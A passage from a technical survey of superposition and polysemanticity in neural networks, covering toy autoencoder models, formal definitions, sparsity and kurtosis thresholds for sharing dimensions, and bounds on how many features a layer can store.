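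Elhage and colleagues (2022) are fairly careful about how far their toy model's results apply to real networks. They expect superposition itself to generalise but are much less sure about the geometric shapes. Their best argument for relevance is that the model's behaviour matches what people see in real networks, such as neurons that respond to a single feature alongside polysemantic ones in the same layer. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) criticises all toy models in the literature for relying on an implicit data-generating process that nobody had formalised. That seems a little harsh on the 2022 paper, which does write down its distribution but leaves implicit how that distribution relates to the world.

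### Superposition, defined for a given set

Listing the features also lets us define superposition precisely. Elhage and colleagues say that a linear representation exhibits superposition if the matrix WᵀW is not invertible. This means that two different lists of real numbers can produce the same h, which is always true when n is larger than m. But WᵀW is also non-invertible when the network drops a feature by shrinking its direction to zero. For example, a network that stores two features at right angles and ignores three others meets the criterion, even though it has no superposition in the usual sense. The criterion works only if we apply it to the features that the network represents.

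Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, give a definition that avoids this problem. They start from a stated set of features, F, and a tolerance, ε. The set is in superposition if two conditions hold:

1. For every feature i in F there is another feature j in F with w_i · w_j ≠ 0.
2. A single decoder ψ achieves R_i² ≥ 1 − ε for every feature i in F.

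The first condition requires overlap and the second requires that the values can still be read. The score is

R_i² = 1 − E[(f_i − ψ(h)_i)²] / Var(f_i),

where E is the average over the feature distribution. Perfect recovery scores 1, and always guessing the feature's average scores 0. A dropped feature fails the second condition.

Shi and colleagues work through a case with two features in one dimension. Each feature is independently 1 with probability p and otherwise 0, and they point in opposite directions, so h = f_1 − f_2. A ReLU decoder reads f_1 from positive values of h and f_2 from negative ones. It fails only when both features are active and cancel, which gives R² = 1 − p/(1 − p), or about 0.947 at p = 0.05. At that p, the pair is in superposition if the tolerance ε is 0.1 but not if it is 0.01, which no decoder could meet. The best linear decoder has an R² of only 0.5, however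 sparse the features are. Prieto and colleagues call this case non-linear superposition, and reserve "linear superposition" for features that a linear decoder can recover to within the tolerance.

The answer depends just as much on F. Let a layer have two neurons, one equal to f_cat and the other to f_car, so that h = (f_cat, f_car). If we list the features as cat and car, the directions are perpendicular and there is no superposition. If we list them as cat and "cat plus car", with s = f_cat + f_car, then

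h = f_cat (1, −1) + s (0, 1).

These two directions have an inner product of −1. Both values can be recovered exactly, since f_cat is the first entry of h and s is the sum of the two entries. Both conditions hold, so the same activation vectors now count as superposition. Shi and colleagues point out that a set of m or fewer features can meet the definition, and they introduce a separate count of recoverable features per dimension for the more interesting case.

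### Why polysemantic neurons are not enough

The definition concerns directions because neurons can be polysemantic even when feature directions don't overlap, as in the earlier example of two perpendicular directions turned by 45°. Those directions are w_1 = (0.71, 0.71) and w_2 = (−0.71, 0.71), so the first neuron's value is 0.71(f_1 − f_2) and the second's is 0.71(f_1 + f_2). WᵀW is the identity matrix, so multiplying h by Wᵀ gives back f_1 and f_2 exactly, even when both are present, and this is not superposition under either definition. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022) draw the same contrast between rotated and overlapping directions in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, then restrict their study to overlap.

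A neuron may also seem to have several meanings simply because its inputs share a word, a possibility raised in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026). For example, a neuron that fires on both river banks and savings banks may be responding to the word "bank" rather than to two separate concepts.

In *Incidental polysemanticity*, Lecomte and colleagues show that the way networks learn can make features share a neuron even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own. Their model resembles the 2022 one, with n features, at least as many neurons, tied weights and a ReLU on the output. They remove the biases, train the network on one feature at a time, and add a penalty on the sum of the absolute activations, which encourages the network to use few neurons per feature.

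Each feature starts with small random weights on all m neurons. Training pushes each weight up in proportion to its current size, while the penalty pushes every nonzero weight down at the same constant rate. Weights above a threshold therefore grow and weights below it shrink. The threshold rises during training until only one neuron is left for the feature, usually the one with the largest weight at the start.

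With n features and m neurons, two features have a 1/m chance of starting with their largest weights, in magnitude, on the same neuron. Half the time those weights have the same sign, and the features compete until at least one is pushed off the neuron. Otherwise the signs are opposite, the ReLU separates the features perfectly, and nothing pushes them apart. There are about n²/2 pairs of features, so we should expect about n²/(4m) shared neurons. For 256 features, that means 64 shared neurons when m is 256 and four when m is 4,096. Experiments over this range matched the predicted trend, and the factor of 1/4 was approximately right.

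This works because the training data never contain two features at once, so features that share a neuron don't interfere with each other. A commenter on the report predicted that polysemanticity would drop sharply, probably to zero, if features were active together often enough. One of the researchers agreed that the result was sensitive to the assumption that features never occur together, but thought it fairly realistic because most unrelated features rarely do. Neither had tested the prediction. A later paper from the project, *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, reports that noise in the neurons can produce the same effect as the penalty.

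The definitions don't quite allow this case to be classed with the rotation as "polysemanticity without superposition". Two features on the same neuron with opposite signs have an inner product of −1 and can both be recovered, so they satisfy Prieto's two conditions. They also make WᵀW non-invertible. They fail only the informal description of superposition as having more features than dimensions. The experiment shows that features can share neurons without a shortage of space. This matters in practice because, if a shortage is the cause, giving the network as many neurons as features should prevent the sharing. Incidental sharing only becomes rare when the number of neurons approaches the square of the number of features.

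### Other ways to supply the list

Later researchers still fix the list of features in advance but change what goes on it. Scherlis and colleagues use standardised variables, so every feature has mean zero and variance one and is uncorrelated with the others. Instead of sparsity they track kurtosis, the average of f_i⁴, which is large for variables that are usually near zero and occasionally far from it. A normally distributed variable has kurtosis 3. A variable that is zero with probability 1 − p, and otherwise takes a positive or negative value of fixed size, has kurtosis 1/p, or 100 at p = 0.01.

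Their network has to compute one number, y = Σ v_i f_i², where v_i is the importance of feature i, rather than reconstruct the features. They acknowledge in a footnote that they could have used a general quadratic formula with cross terms such as f_1 f_2. Leaving out the cross terms amounts to choosing the features to be the principal axes of the target, the perpendicular directions along which it separates into a sum of squares. The features therefore come from the task, which is arguably more principled than declaring them. But the task doesn't always determine a unique set of features. If all the v_i are equal, every set of perpendicular axes gives a sum of squares, so only the input distribution can distinguish between them. If the inputs also follow a bell curve, the distribution can't distinguish between them either, because their formula for the expected loss gives the same result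 for every rotation of the features.

*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) uses binary features, each present or absent. A network succeeds if its nonzero outputs correspond exactly to the active features, regardless of the outputs' sizes. This criterion is feasible only with binary features, because a feature with a tiny positive value would be too easy to lose. Using it instead of squared error makes theorems easier to prove, but a network that misses even one feature out of a thousand fails.

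Toy models also show how a sparsity assumption can remove ambiguity. If three arrows 120° apart in a plane represent red, green and blue, a dark red with one third of full red and no green or blue lands on the same point as a salmon with full red and two thirds each of green and blue. If we stipulate that at most two primaries are active, the point can only be dark red, but salmon and white can no longer be represented.

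Unlike these models, which use invented distributions, Prieto and colleagues take theirs from real text. They split WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, into chunks of 20 lines or paragraphs and give each chunk 10,000 binary features, one for each of the most frequent words after removing common function words. A feature is 1 if its word appears anywhere in the chunk. They train the 2022 autoencoder on the resulting set of about 1.6 million examples, with every word equally important. How often words such as "December" and "Christmas" occur together therefore comes from the text, and this co-occurrence matters because the network can use one word as evidence for the other.

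This makes only the distribution more realistic. The researchers still decide that the features are words, whereas a language model might have a single feature for both "Christmas" and "Xmas", several for "bank", or some that match no word. Theorists studying how performance grows with model size have similarly treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature, which gives a definite number of features, n, and a measurable frequency for each.

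Prieto and colleagues trained a network on pairs drawn from 1,000 US cities to predict which quadrant one city lies in relative to the other. For this task, two map coordinates describe what the network uses better than the obvious list of 1,000 features, each marking the presence of one city. A linear probe trained on some of the cities predicted the coordinates of the rest with an R² of 0.98. When only the few directions that carried the coordinates were kept, the network was still 93% accurate, compared with 98% when intact.

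### When the network represents its training examples

Even a complete and correct list doesn't guarantee that the network will learn the features on it. The original experiments generated fresh inputs throughout training, so the network was never limited to a fixed data set. In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) trained the same kind of network on a fixed set of T examples. They used 10,000 equally important features, each active with probability p = 0.001, so a typical example had about ten active features. They scaled every example to length one and gave the network only two dimensions so that they could plot everything.

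When T, the number of training examples, was small, the 10,000 feature directions were scattered irregularly, but the activation vectors of the training examples sat at the corners of a regular polygon with T sides. The network had stored the examples in superposition, much as it would normally store features. With very large data sets, it stored features again. Five of them formed a pentagon, and the network largely ignored the other 9,995. At intermediate sizes, the solutions were hard to interpret, and the error on new data rose before it fell.

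This makes sense because reconstructing a few known examples is easier than handling 10,000 features that could appear in any combination. The examples are also ideal for superposition, since exactly one is present at a time. Two random examples share an active feature only about 1% of the time, so nearly all pairs are perpendicular before compression. Henighan and colleagues say they chose the set-up to produce the most extreme version of the effect.

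The effect seems robust within toy models. Marius Hobbhahn, then a doctoral student, found similar results with a tenth as many features and less sparsity, and Adam Jermyn, an independent researcher, reproduced the three regimes. Jermyn's networks switched to storing features at about 20,000 examples, compared with 5,000 in the original, and neither he nor the original team could explain the difference. Jermyn also varied p and found that networks with two dimensions switched to features once each feature had appeared roughly ten times in the data, though the pattern was less clear with more dimensions. In another test, repeating one example five times in a data set of 30,000 was enough for the network to store it alongside four ordinary features, in place of the fifth.

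Henighan and colleagues call the memorised examples "single data point features". In this usage, "being training example 3" is a feature of the network even though it was never on the researchers' list, and most of the properties on the list are not features of the network. Someone who saw only the activation vectors could easily mistake memorised examples for properties on the list. A network that has memorised five examples places them at the corners of a pentagon. A network that has learned five features from a very large data set also produces activation vectors along the lines from a pentagon's centre to its corners, because most inputs contain at most one of those features.

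## How sparsity changes the cost of interference

The regular pentagon can store five features in two dimensions with little error because most inputs contain at most one of them. The case of two features and one dimension shows most clearly how rare features must be for this kind of sharing to be worthwhile.

### Two features in one dimension

In the example by Shi and colleagues, a layer stores two independent binary features as one number, h = f_1 − f_2, and a decoder reads them as ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). There are only four possible inputs:

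| f_1, f_2 | Probability | h | Readings | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | (1 − p)² | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | p(1 − p) | 1 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | p(1 − p) | −1 | 0, 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | p² | 0 | 0, 0 | 2 |

The average total error is therefore 2p². If h instead keeps only feature 1, so that h = f_1, and feature 2 is always read as zero, the error is 1 whenever feature 2 is active, or p on average. Sharing is better when 2p² < p, which means p < 1/2. At p = 0.1, the average errors are 0.02 for sharing and 0.1 for keeping one feature.

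Each shared feature has an average error of p² and a variance of p(1 − p), so

R² = 1 − p²/(p(1 − p)) = 1 − p/(1 − p).

The ReLU decoder's R² for feature 1 is 0.889 at p = 0.1 and approaches 1 as p shrinks. For a linear decoder, the best possible R² is the squared correlation between f_1 and h. Their covariance is p(1 − p) and h has variance 2p(1 − p), so the ceiling is 1/2 at every p. Sparsity doesn't raise this ceiling because a linear decoder makes an error about feature 1 whenever feature 2 is active alone, and as p falls, those errors become rarer only at the same rate as feature 1 itself. The ReLU removes them and leaves only the errors that occur when both features are active. The probability of both being active is p², which falls much faster than p, but this depends on the features being independent.

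The crossover at 1/2 depends on what the decoder guesses. Shi and colleagues note that a decoder can do better on a dropped feature by guessing its average, p, instead of zero. This reduces the error from p to p(1 − p), so sharing has the lower error only below p = 1/3. But the shared code can also guess better. When h = 0, the probability that both features are active is q = p²/(p² + (1 − p)²). The readings ReLU(q ± (1 − q)h) equal q when h = 0 and remain exact when only one feature is active. With both improvements, the crossover returns to 1/2.

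The distribution of values also matters. If active features take values uniformly between 0 and 1, the shared code without a bias has a total error of p²/3, while dropping a feature and guessing its average gives an error of p/3 − p²/4. The crossover is at p = 4/7. In all these versions, sharing is far better at p = 0.1, and the nonlinearity is essential. For binary features, the best linear decoder of the shared code has a total error of p(1 − p), the same as dropping one feature and guessing its average.

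### Feature benefit and interference

Elhage and colleagues explain the same trade-off for larger networks by splitting the loss in two. For a network without a ReLU, they adapt a result by Saxe and colleagues on linear networks, which gives a loss that behaves like

L ~ Σ_i I_i (1 − |w_i|²)² + Σ_{i≠j} I_j (w_j · w_i)².

*Toy Models of Superposition* calls the first sum in the loss "feature benefit". Each of its terms falls to zero as the length of the feature's direction approaches one, so representing more features lowers this sum. The second sum, "interference", grows with the squared overlap between directions.

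In a linear network, interference always cancels whatever an extra feature would gain. Take two equally important features in one dimension and let x and y be their squared lengths. The loss is

(1 − x)² + (1 − y)² + 2xy = 1 + (1 − x − y)².

It never falls below 1, which the network can already reach by keeping one feature and dropping the other.

For the ReLU network, Elhage and colleagues group the inputs by how many features are active:

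L = (1 − p)ⁿ L_0 + p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ L_1 + … + pⁿ L_n,

where L_k adds up the losses for all the combinations of k active features. L_0, the loss on empty inputs, only penalises positive biases. When p is small enough, the next term matters most. If the active feature has value 1, that term is

L_1 = Σ_i I_i (1 − ReLU(|w_i|² + b_i))² + Σ_{i≠j} I_j ReLU(w_j · w_i + b_j)².

The overlap is now inside a ReLU, which sets negative interference to zero when only one feature is active. With no bias, an overlap of −0.3 therefore adds no squared error, whereas it would add 0.09 in the linear network. An overlap of +0.3 still adds 0.09 unless a negative bias filters it out.

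Negative interference does cause error when two overlapping features are active together, because each reduces the other's reading. In the two-feature example, the loss is zero when at most one feature is active (L_0 = L_1 = 0) and 2 when both are (L_2 = 2), which gives the expected loss of 2p².

### What the trained networks did

Elhage and colleagues tested this with n = 20 features, m = 5 dimensions and importance 0.7^i for feature i. A linear network stored only the five most important features, however sparse the data were. A ReLU network did the same when every feature was always active. As p fell, it also began to store less important features, arranging them in antipodal pairs (two features pointing in opposite directions). The most important features kept their own dimensions until the data were sparser still. At the sparsest settings, all the features shared dimensions, and the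 network used positive overlaps, with negative biases to filter out the resulting interference. Networks with n = 80, m = 20 and importance 0.9^i gave similar results.

Antipodal pairs have only negative overlaps, so they cause no error on inputs with one active feature, but they hold just two features per dimension. In a smaller experiment with five features of unequal importance in two dimensions, the network stored only the four most important features at p = 0.2, as two antipodal pairs. At p = 0.1, it stored all five by arranging them in a pentagon.

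To separate the effects of importance and sparsity, the team drew phase diagrams, which show the solution the network learns under each combination of conditions. They began with n = 2 and m = 1. The first feature had importance 1, the second had importance between 0.1 and 10, and p ranged from 1 down to 0.01. At each point they trained ten networks, discarded the one with the highest loss and averaged the rest. The second feature could be dropped, share the dimension with the first, or occupy it alone.

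They compared the results with the calculated losses of three candidate codes, W = (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, −1). The boundaries follow from the same arithmetic as before. With uniform values, no bias on the shared pair, and a second feature of importance I ≤ 1, sharing beats dropping it when

p < 4I/(2 + 5I).

Storing two equally important features in one dimension gives a lower loss than storing only one if each is active with probability below 4/7. If the second feature matters a tenth as much, the threshold falls to 0.16, because sharing the dimension also makes the more important feature harder to recover accurately. The loss curves for the two options cross at the threshold, so the best option changes abruptly there. Elhage and colleagues therefore call this a first-order phase change.

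"Toy Models of Superposition" repeats the exercise with n = 3 features and m = 2 dimensions, varying the importance of the third feature. In the arrangements it compares, the third feature is dropped, replaces one of the others, forms an antipodal pair with one of them, or has its own dimension while the other two form a pair. It leaves out the triangle, with three directions 120° apart, which is a significant omission when the features have similar importance. For three equally important binary features, the triangle has a total error of 1.5p² + 1.5p³, compared with 2p² for a pair plus a separate feature, so the triangle is better whenever p < 1/3.

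Tom McGrath, a research scientist at DeepMind, found another missing solution when he solved the two-feature case exactly, without biases, in a comment published with the paper by Elhage and colleagues. When both features were common and important, the best directions were nearly identical rather than opposite, with w_1 ≈ w_2 ≈ 1/√2. He called this the "confused feature" regime because the network outputs roughly the average of the two values for each feature. If both features are always active, with values uniform between 0 and 1, the total error is 1/12, compared with 1/3 for dropping one. Much of that gap comes from the missing bias. With a bias, the network could output the dropped feature's average, which would reduce the error from dropping it to 1/12 as well.

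McGrath also found combinations of sparsity and importance where the loss has two minima, and training may end in the worse one. An observed phase diagram therefore shows the solutions training tends to reach, which may not be the best ones.

### The kurtosis threshold

It would be natural to conclude that features share dimensions once they are sparse enough. For their target, y = Σ v_i f_i², Scherlis and colleagues found a condition on the features' kurtosis instead (the average of f_i⁴, here written κ). If the features are independent, the expected loss is

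(κ − 1) Σ_i (|w_i|² − v_i)² + 2 Σ_{i≠j} (w_i · w_j)².

The first sum measures how far each feature's weight is from its correct value, v_i. The second arises because overlapping directions make the output depend on products such as f_1 f_2, which don't appear in the target. Kurtosis multiplies only the first sum, so higher kurtosis makes accepting some overlap more worthwhile.

Two features with v = 1 in one dimension are enough to find the threshold. Keeping one and dropping the other gives a loss of κ − 1. If they share equally, the best squared length for each is (κ − 1)/(κ + 1), and the loss is

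4(κ − 1)/(κ + 1).

This is lower exactly when κ > 3. At κ = 10, sharing gives about 3.3 and dropping one feature gives 9. Scherlis and colleagues prove the result for any number of features. When κ is at most 3, it is optimal to give each feature a whole dimension or nothing, though sharing does equally well at exactly 3. Above 3, the most important features get their own dimensions, the least important get nothing, and those in between share. The features that share span a range of importance with a factor of (κ − 1)/2, which is 4.5 at κ = 10 and about 50 at κ = 100.

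Sparsity raises kurtosis, but the two are different. If a feature is active with probability p, its kurtosis is 1/p times the kurtosis of its values when active. The threshold in p therefore depends on those values:

| Values when active | Kurtosis of the feature | Sharing requires |
|---|---|---|
| fixed size, either sign | 1/p | p < 1/3 |
| uniform around zero | 9/(5p) | p < 0.6 |
| bell curve | 3/p | p < 1 |

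In this model, sparsity is neither necessary nor sufficient for superposition. A feature of the first kind with p = 0.4 is zero on most inputs but still is not represented in superposition. A feature that is never zero can be represented in superposition if its distribution has heavy enough tails, as the Laplace distribution does, with a kurtosis of 6.

The threshold of 3 is specific to this loss. A binary feature with p = 0.3 has a kurtosis of about 1.8 after rescaling to mean zero and variance one, well below 3. Yet in the ReLU example at the start of this section, letting two such features share gives a lower total error (0.18) than dropping one and guessing its average (0.21).

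The overall pattern seems more robust than the number. Scherlis and colleagues trained versions of their network with quadratic, ReLU and GeLU (a smooth relative of ReLU) activations. In each version, features at low kurtosis switched abruptly between having no dimension and having a whole one, while at high kurtosis they shared dimensions over a widening range. The details depended on the model. In the 2022 autoencoder, features often took up half a dimension each, as antipodal pairs do, whereas in the quadratic model their shares varied smoothly.

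### Rarely active, or few active at once

Sparsity can mean a small p or a small k, which neuroscientists call lifetime sparseness and population sparseness, respectively. *Bidirectional generative adversarial representation learning for natural stimulus synthesis* defines the first by one unit's responses across many stimuli and the second by many units' responses to one stimulus. In a toy model with equal activation probabilities, k averages np, so when n is large, k can be large even though p is small. In the earlier example of a thousand features with p = 0.01, only about one input in 2,000 has fewer than two active features.

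The argument from L_1 can still work for such a network, even though inputs with one active feature are almost never seen, if each feature overlaps with only a few others. Suppose the thousand features form 500 antipodal pairs, each in its own dimension. Only its partner then interferes with a feature, and that partner is active 1% of the time. Elhage and colleagues observed that their trained networks often divided features into small groups of this kind, with no overlap between groups.

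Antipodal pairs and the two-feature crossover require only that features activate rarely. The kurtosis result applies to one feature's distribution at a time, not directly to the number of features active together. That number becomes important when a layer is so crowded that each direction overlaps with nearly all the others.

Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, analysed that crowded case, using the 2022 model with equally important features and values uniform between 0 and 2. They first showed that some sharing always pays when p is small. If every dimension already holds one feature, adding another opposite an existing one saves an error of order p and costs an error of order p², whatever n is. The next question is how far this can go. They approximated the directions as random, with an average squared overlap of about 1/m. Each of the np active features then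 adds to the interference, whose variance is proportional to np/m. For rare features in a wide enough layer, the cost per feature is approximately

- 4p/3 if the network drops it;
- (2p/3) · (np/m) · ln(1/p) if the network represents all the features.

The loss from dropping a feature and the loss from representing it both have a leading factor of p, because a rare feature adds little loss when dropped and rarely needs to be read when represented. This factor cancels in their ratio, which depends mainly on np/m, the number of active features per dimension. With n = 10,000, p = 0.005 and m = 1,000, representing a feature adds about 13% as much loss as dropping it. With ten times as many features at the same p, the ratio would be about 1.3, although the approximation is rough there. A feature of a given rarity can therefore be worth representing in one network but not in another.

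Trained networks matched the predicted trends. The loss grew roughly in proportion to np in narrow layers, where the network dropped many features, and roughly in proportion to the square of np in wide layers. But the main experiments kept n at 10,000, so p and np rose together, and the distinction between their effects rests more on the formula than on the data.

"Few active at once" can mean few on average or never more than a fixed number, k. Ivanitskiy and colleagues model these cases separately. In the first model, features activate independently, and the guarantees allow an average of up to about m/log n active features. In the second, any combination of at most k features can be active, and the guarantees allow k to reach only about √m because they must hold for even the worst combinations.

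Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026), in *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, replaced the ReLU with an odd power such as the cube, and their result depends on both kinds of sparsity. Cubing suppresses interference because it shrinks small readings much more than large ones, turning 0.3 into 0.027 while leaving 1 unchanged. For independent features with values symmetric around zero, they proved that linear or non-overlapping codes can reduce the loss by at most order pm. With cubing and at least m³ features, superposition can achieve a reduction of order pm³ when p is below about 1/m³. At m = 10, that reduction is a hundred times larger, up to constant factors, for features active on fewer than one input in a thousand. Their construction stores m³ features, so this limit on p also means that on average at most about one stored feature is active at a time.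 For more common features, their upper and lower bounds no longer match, and simulations with m = 10 and m = 15 didn't settle which is closer.

### When some features are more common than others

Most of these results give every feature the same activation probability, but real features surely differ. Dropping a binary feature with activation probability p_i and importance I_i adds I_i p_i(1 − p_i) to the loss, so for rare features, doubling the probability raises this loss about as much as doubling the importance.

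Elhage and colleagues varied how common one feature was in the regular pentagon, with n = 5, m = 2 and p = 0.05. The other four directions moved away from that feature's direction when it became more common and closer when it became rarer. Once it was rare enough, the network stopped representing it and arranged the remaining four as two antipodal pairs. The change was abrupt because it happened where the losses of the two arrangements crossed.

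Guo and colleagues found similar behaviour on a much larger scale, with 10,000 features whose probabilities fell off as a power law and about ten active at once. In one setting, the most common feature was about six times as common as the rarest. As they widened the layer, the network tended to represent common features first and rare ones last. When they made the probabilities more unequal but kept the average number of active features fixed, the layer had to be wider to represent every feature, yet the loss fell. Their first approximation, which gave all represented features equal space, predicted no change in the loss. They could explain the fall only by including the extra space that common features receive, which protects those features from interference.

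A small experiment seems to show the opposite. In *Effects of Non-Uniform Sparsity on Superposition in Toy Models*, Jain (2024) trained networks with five features of unequal frequency in two dimensions, using eight random seeds for each set-up. None represented all five, which fits the finding that unequal frequencies delay full representation. But when the features were equally important, the networks dropped the most common ones. One commenter suggested that common features take up too much room, and another that the network was predicting them with its biases. Jain replied that the bias explanation didn't account for why the networks dropped the most common features only when importance was equal.

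Both suggestions are plausible if the dropped features were active on a large share of inputs. For values uniform between 0 and 1, the error from dropping a feature and guessing its average is p/3 − p²/4, which rises with p until p = 2/3 and then falls. Dropping a feature that is always active gives an error of 1/12, the same as dropping one that is active a third of the time, but keeping the always-active feature causes interference three times as often. The networks of Guo and colleagues, and the pentagon at p = 0.05, contained rare features, for which the error from dropping a feature still rises with p.

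## How many features fit, and under which assumptions

Suppose a layer has m = 1,000 dimensions, researchers have agreed on a list of n = 10,000 features, and about 20 of them are active on a typical input. Shi and colleagues distinguish seven quantities that papers discuss under the heading of capacity, and the features seem to fit in this layer by some of them but not by others. Some of the seven describe only how the directions w_i are arranged. Others give the width a layer needs for a particular decoder to read its features, or for the network to compute new features from them.

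### Sharing out the dimensions

Feature capacity measures how much of a dimension a feature has to itself:

C_i = ‖w_i‖⁴ / Σ_j (w_i · w_j)².

The sum includes j = i, so C_i is 1 for a feature perpendicular to all the others and falls as other directions overlap with w_i. Scherlis and colleagues used this quantity in the work that produced the kurtosis threshold. Shi and colleagues show that it is identical to the "feature dimensionality" that Elhage and colleagues measured in their toy models.

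In an antipodal pair, each direction has a squared overlap of 1 with itself and 1 with its partner, so C_i = 1/2. In a regular pentagon, each direction's squared overlaps with the other four add up to 1.5, so C_i = 1/(1 + 1.5) = 2/5. In both cases the capacities add up to the number of dimensions, which is 1 for the pair and 2 for the pentagon.

The total can never exceed m. To see why, let G = WᵀW, and let e_i be the list of n numbers with a one in place i and zeros elsewhere. The rows of W span a space of at most m dimensions, and Ge_i always lies in it. If P is the perpendicular projection onto that space, then

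‖w_i‖² = e_i · Ge_i = Pe_i · Ge_i ≤ ‖Pe_i‖ ‖Ge_i‖.

Since ‖Ge_i‖² is the sum in the denominator of C_i, squaring both sides gives C_i ≤ ‖Pe_i‖². The numbers ‖Pe_i‖² add up to the dimension of the space, which is at most m.

This does not limit the number of features, n. A total of 1,000 dimensions can be split among ten thousand features with a tenth of a dimension each, or a million with a thousandth each. C_i also does not measure how well a decoder recovers the feature. For an antipodal pair, C_i is 1/2 at every activation probability p, but the ReLU decoder's R² for binary features rises from 0 to 0.999 as p falls from 0.5 to 0.001.

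### The least possible overlap

The Welch bound limits how far apart n directions of length one can be. The diagonal entries of G are all 1, so its eigenvalues add up to n. At most m of them are nonzero, so their squares add up to at least n²/m. That is also the sum of all the squared entries of G, and subtracting the n diagonal ones leaves at least n(n − m)/m for the overlaps. Averaged over the n(n − 1) off-diagonal entries, this means that some pair must satisfy

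|w_i · w_j| ≥ √((n − m) / (m(n − 1))).

For n = 10,000 and m = 1,000, the right-hand side is 0.03. Adding more features barely changes it, since it never rises above 1/√m, or about 0.032.

Suppose 20 features are active with value 1, and every overlap is exactly 0.03 or −0.03. The reading of an absent feature is then a sum of 20 such terms. If the signs are random, the terms mostly cancel, and the interference is typically about √20 × 0.03 ≈ 0.13. If all the signs are positive, it is 0.6. If a present feature's overlaps with the other 19 active features are all negative, its reading falls from 1 to 0.43, so an absent feature can read higher than a present one.

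Directions can all overlap equally only for some combinations of n and m. When such a set meets the Welch bound, it is called an equiangular tight frame. Random directions have the same typical overlap, but their individual overlaps vary more. In this layer, the 20 random directions that overlap most positively with a given w_i would together produce a reading of about 2, twice what the feature itself produces. Those 20 will practically never be active together if features are independent, but they might be if features are correlated.

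Typical interference of 0.13 is acceptable if we only need to know whether a binary feature is present. With a threshold at 1/2, about one absent feature in 10,000 will cross it by chance, which is roughly one mistaken feature per input. The same readings do very badly when measured by R². A feature with p = 0.002 has a variance of only about 0.002, while the squared interference averages 0.018, so always guessing the feature's average would give about one-ninth of the squared error. Shi and colleagues give a limit that covers every linear decoder, including ones whose readout vectors differ from the w_i. For independent features of equal variance, the total squared error is at least n − m times that variance. The average R² is therefore at most m/n, which is 0.1 here.

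### Many directions, few readable sums

The claim that a layer can hold exponentially many features usually refers to pairs of directions. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, give a standard construction. Each entry of each direction is 1/√m or −1/√m, chosen by a coin flip. The probability that two such directions overlap by more than μ is at most 2 exp(−mμ²/2). There are about n²/2 pairs, so some choice keeps every overlap within μ as long as

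n ≤ exp(mμ²/4).

With μ = 0.2, this gives 22,000 directions in 1,000 dimensions and 485 million in 2,000. Doubling the width squares the count.

But the layer has to hold sums of directions, and overlaps add up. Twenty active features with overlaps of up to 0.2 could cause interference of up to 4. Even with perfect spacing, a sum can be unreadable. The three arrows at 120°, for example, cancel to zero when all are equally active.

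To keep the total interference below ε for every set of k active features, it is enough to make each overlap smaller than ε/k. Putting μ = ε/k into the formula gives a width of

m = 4k² ln n / ε².

The number of features that fit is still exponential in m, but the required width now grows with the square of k. For k = 20 and ε = 1/2, the formula requires about 59,000 dimensions for 10,000 features, even though 10,000 dimensions would be enough to give each feature its own. The guarantee is useful only for much larger feature sets. For example, a billion features would need about 133,000 dimensions.

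A cleverer arrangement can't do much better. Garg and colleagues prove that reading all n features to within a fixed error ε with a single linear map, for every combination of k active features, requires a width m of at least order (k²/log k) · log(n/k). In their proof, each feature can have a readout vector v_i that differs from its direction w_i. The overlaps v_i · w_j form a matrix of rank at most m, but a matrix with ones on the diagonal and small enough entries elsewhere must have high rank. If m is too small, any large enough group of features therefore contains a pair that interferes by more than ε/k. Counting these pairs shows that some feature receives this much interference from at least 2k others. At least k of those push its reading in the same direction, and when they are all active the error exceeds ε.

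Separate readout vectors also mean that feature directions don't have to be nearly perpendicular. Garg's team start from nearly perpendicular directions, add one large vector to all of them, and add a different large vector to all the readout vectors. If the two added vectors are nearly perpendicular to each other and to everything else, the readings barely change, even though the feature directions now almost coincide. The Welch bound constrains the overlaps among the feature directions w_i, but a linear readout needs a small overlap between each readout vector v_i and the *other* features' directions. If all the vectors have lengths close to one, this again becomes nearly the same as requiring the feature directions to be nearly perpendicular.

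For binary features, Garg and colleagues show that the k² lower bound still holds if the decoder adds a bias and any increasing activation function, such as a ReLU. If the ReLU's output is positive exactly when the feature is present, the linear reading before the ReLU already separates the two cases, so the bound applies to that reading. The ReLU made it possible to fit two features in one dimension in the earlier example because the measure there was average error, and the decoder could fail whenever both features were active.

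### Better decoders and luckier inputs

Sparse optimisation, the approach used in compressed sensing, avoids the k² factor. With suitable directions, such as random ones, it recovers every combination of k features exactly from a width of about k log(n/k). Leaving out constant factors, this width is 124 for the example layer, compared with about 3,700 for k² log n. *Lower Bounds for Sparse Recovery* (2011) shows that no linear compression can improve on the order k log(n/k) for general inputs, which may be only approximately sparse. A nonlinear scheme could store the k largest values and their positions in a list of length proportional to k.

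Counting bits allows even more features. There are about 2²⁰⁵ ways to choose 20 features out of 10,000, so 205 bits are enough to specify which are active. If each of the 1,000 coordinates can take 256 distinguishable values, h can carry 8,000 bits, which is more than enough. The difficulty is in reading the information. This also limits what the sparse-optimisation result implies for the network, because a researcher can run an optimisation on h, but a neuron in the next layer only takes one weighted sum and applies one activation function.

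Ivanitskiy and colleagues study roughly what such neurons can do, using the decoder ReLU(WᵀWf + b). Their guarantees allow about m/log n active features when the set is random, but only about √m when they must hold for every set. With k active features, worst-case interference grows like k/√m, which stays below 1/2 only while k is at most about √m/2. Random interference partly cancels, so it grows like √(k/m). The log n arises because this interference must stay far enough below 1/2 that none of the n readings goes wrong by chance.

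| Decoder | Sets of active features it must handle | Width for k active features |
|---|---|---|
| One linear map | every set | k² log n suffices, nearly k² is necessary |
| Linear map, then bias and ReLU | every set | nearly k² is still necessary |
| Linear map, then bias and ReLU | most random sets | k log n suffices for well-spread directions |
| Sparse optimisation | every set | k log(n/k) suffices for suitable directions |

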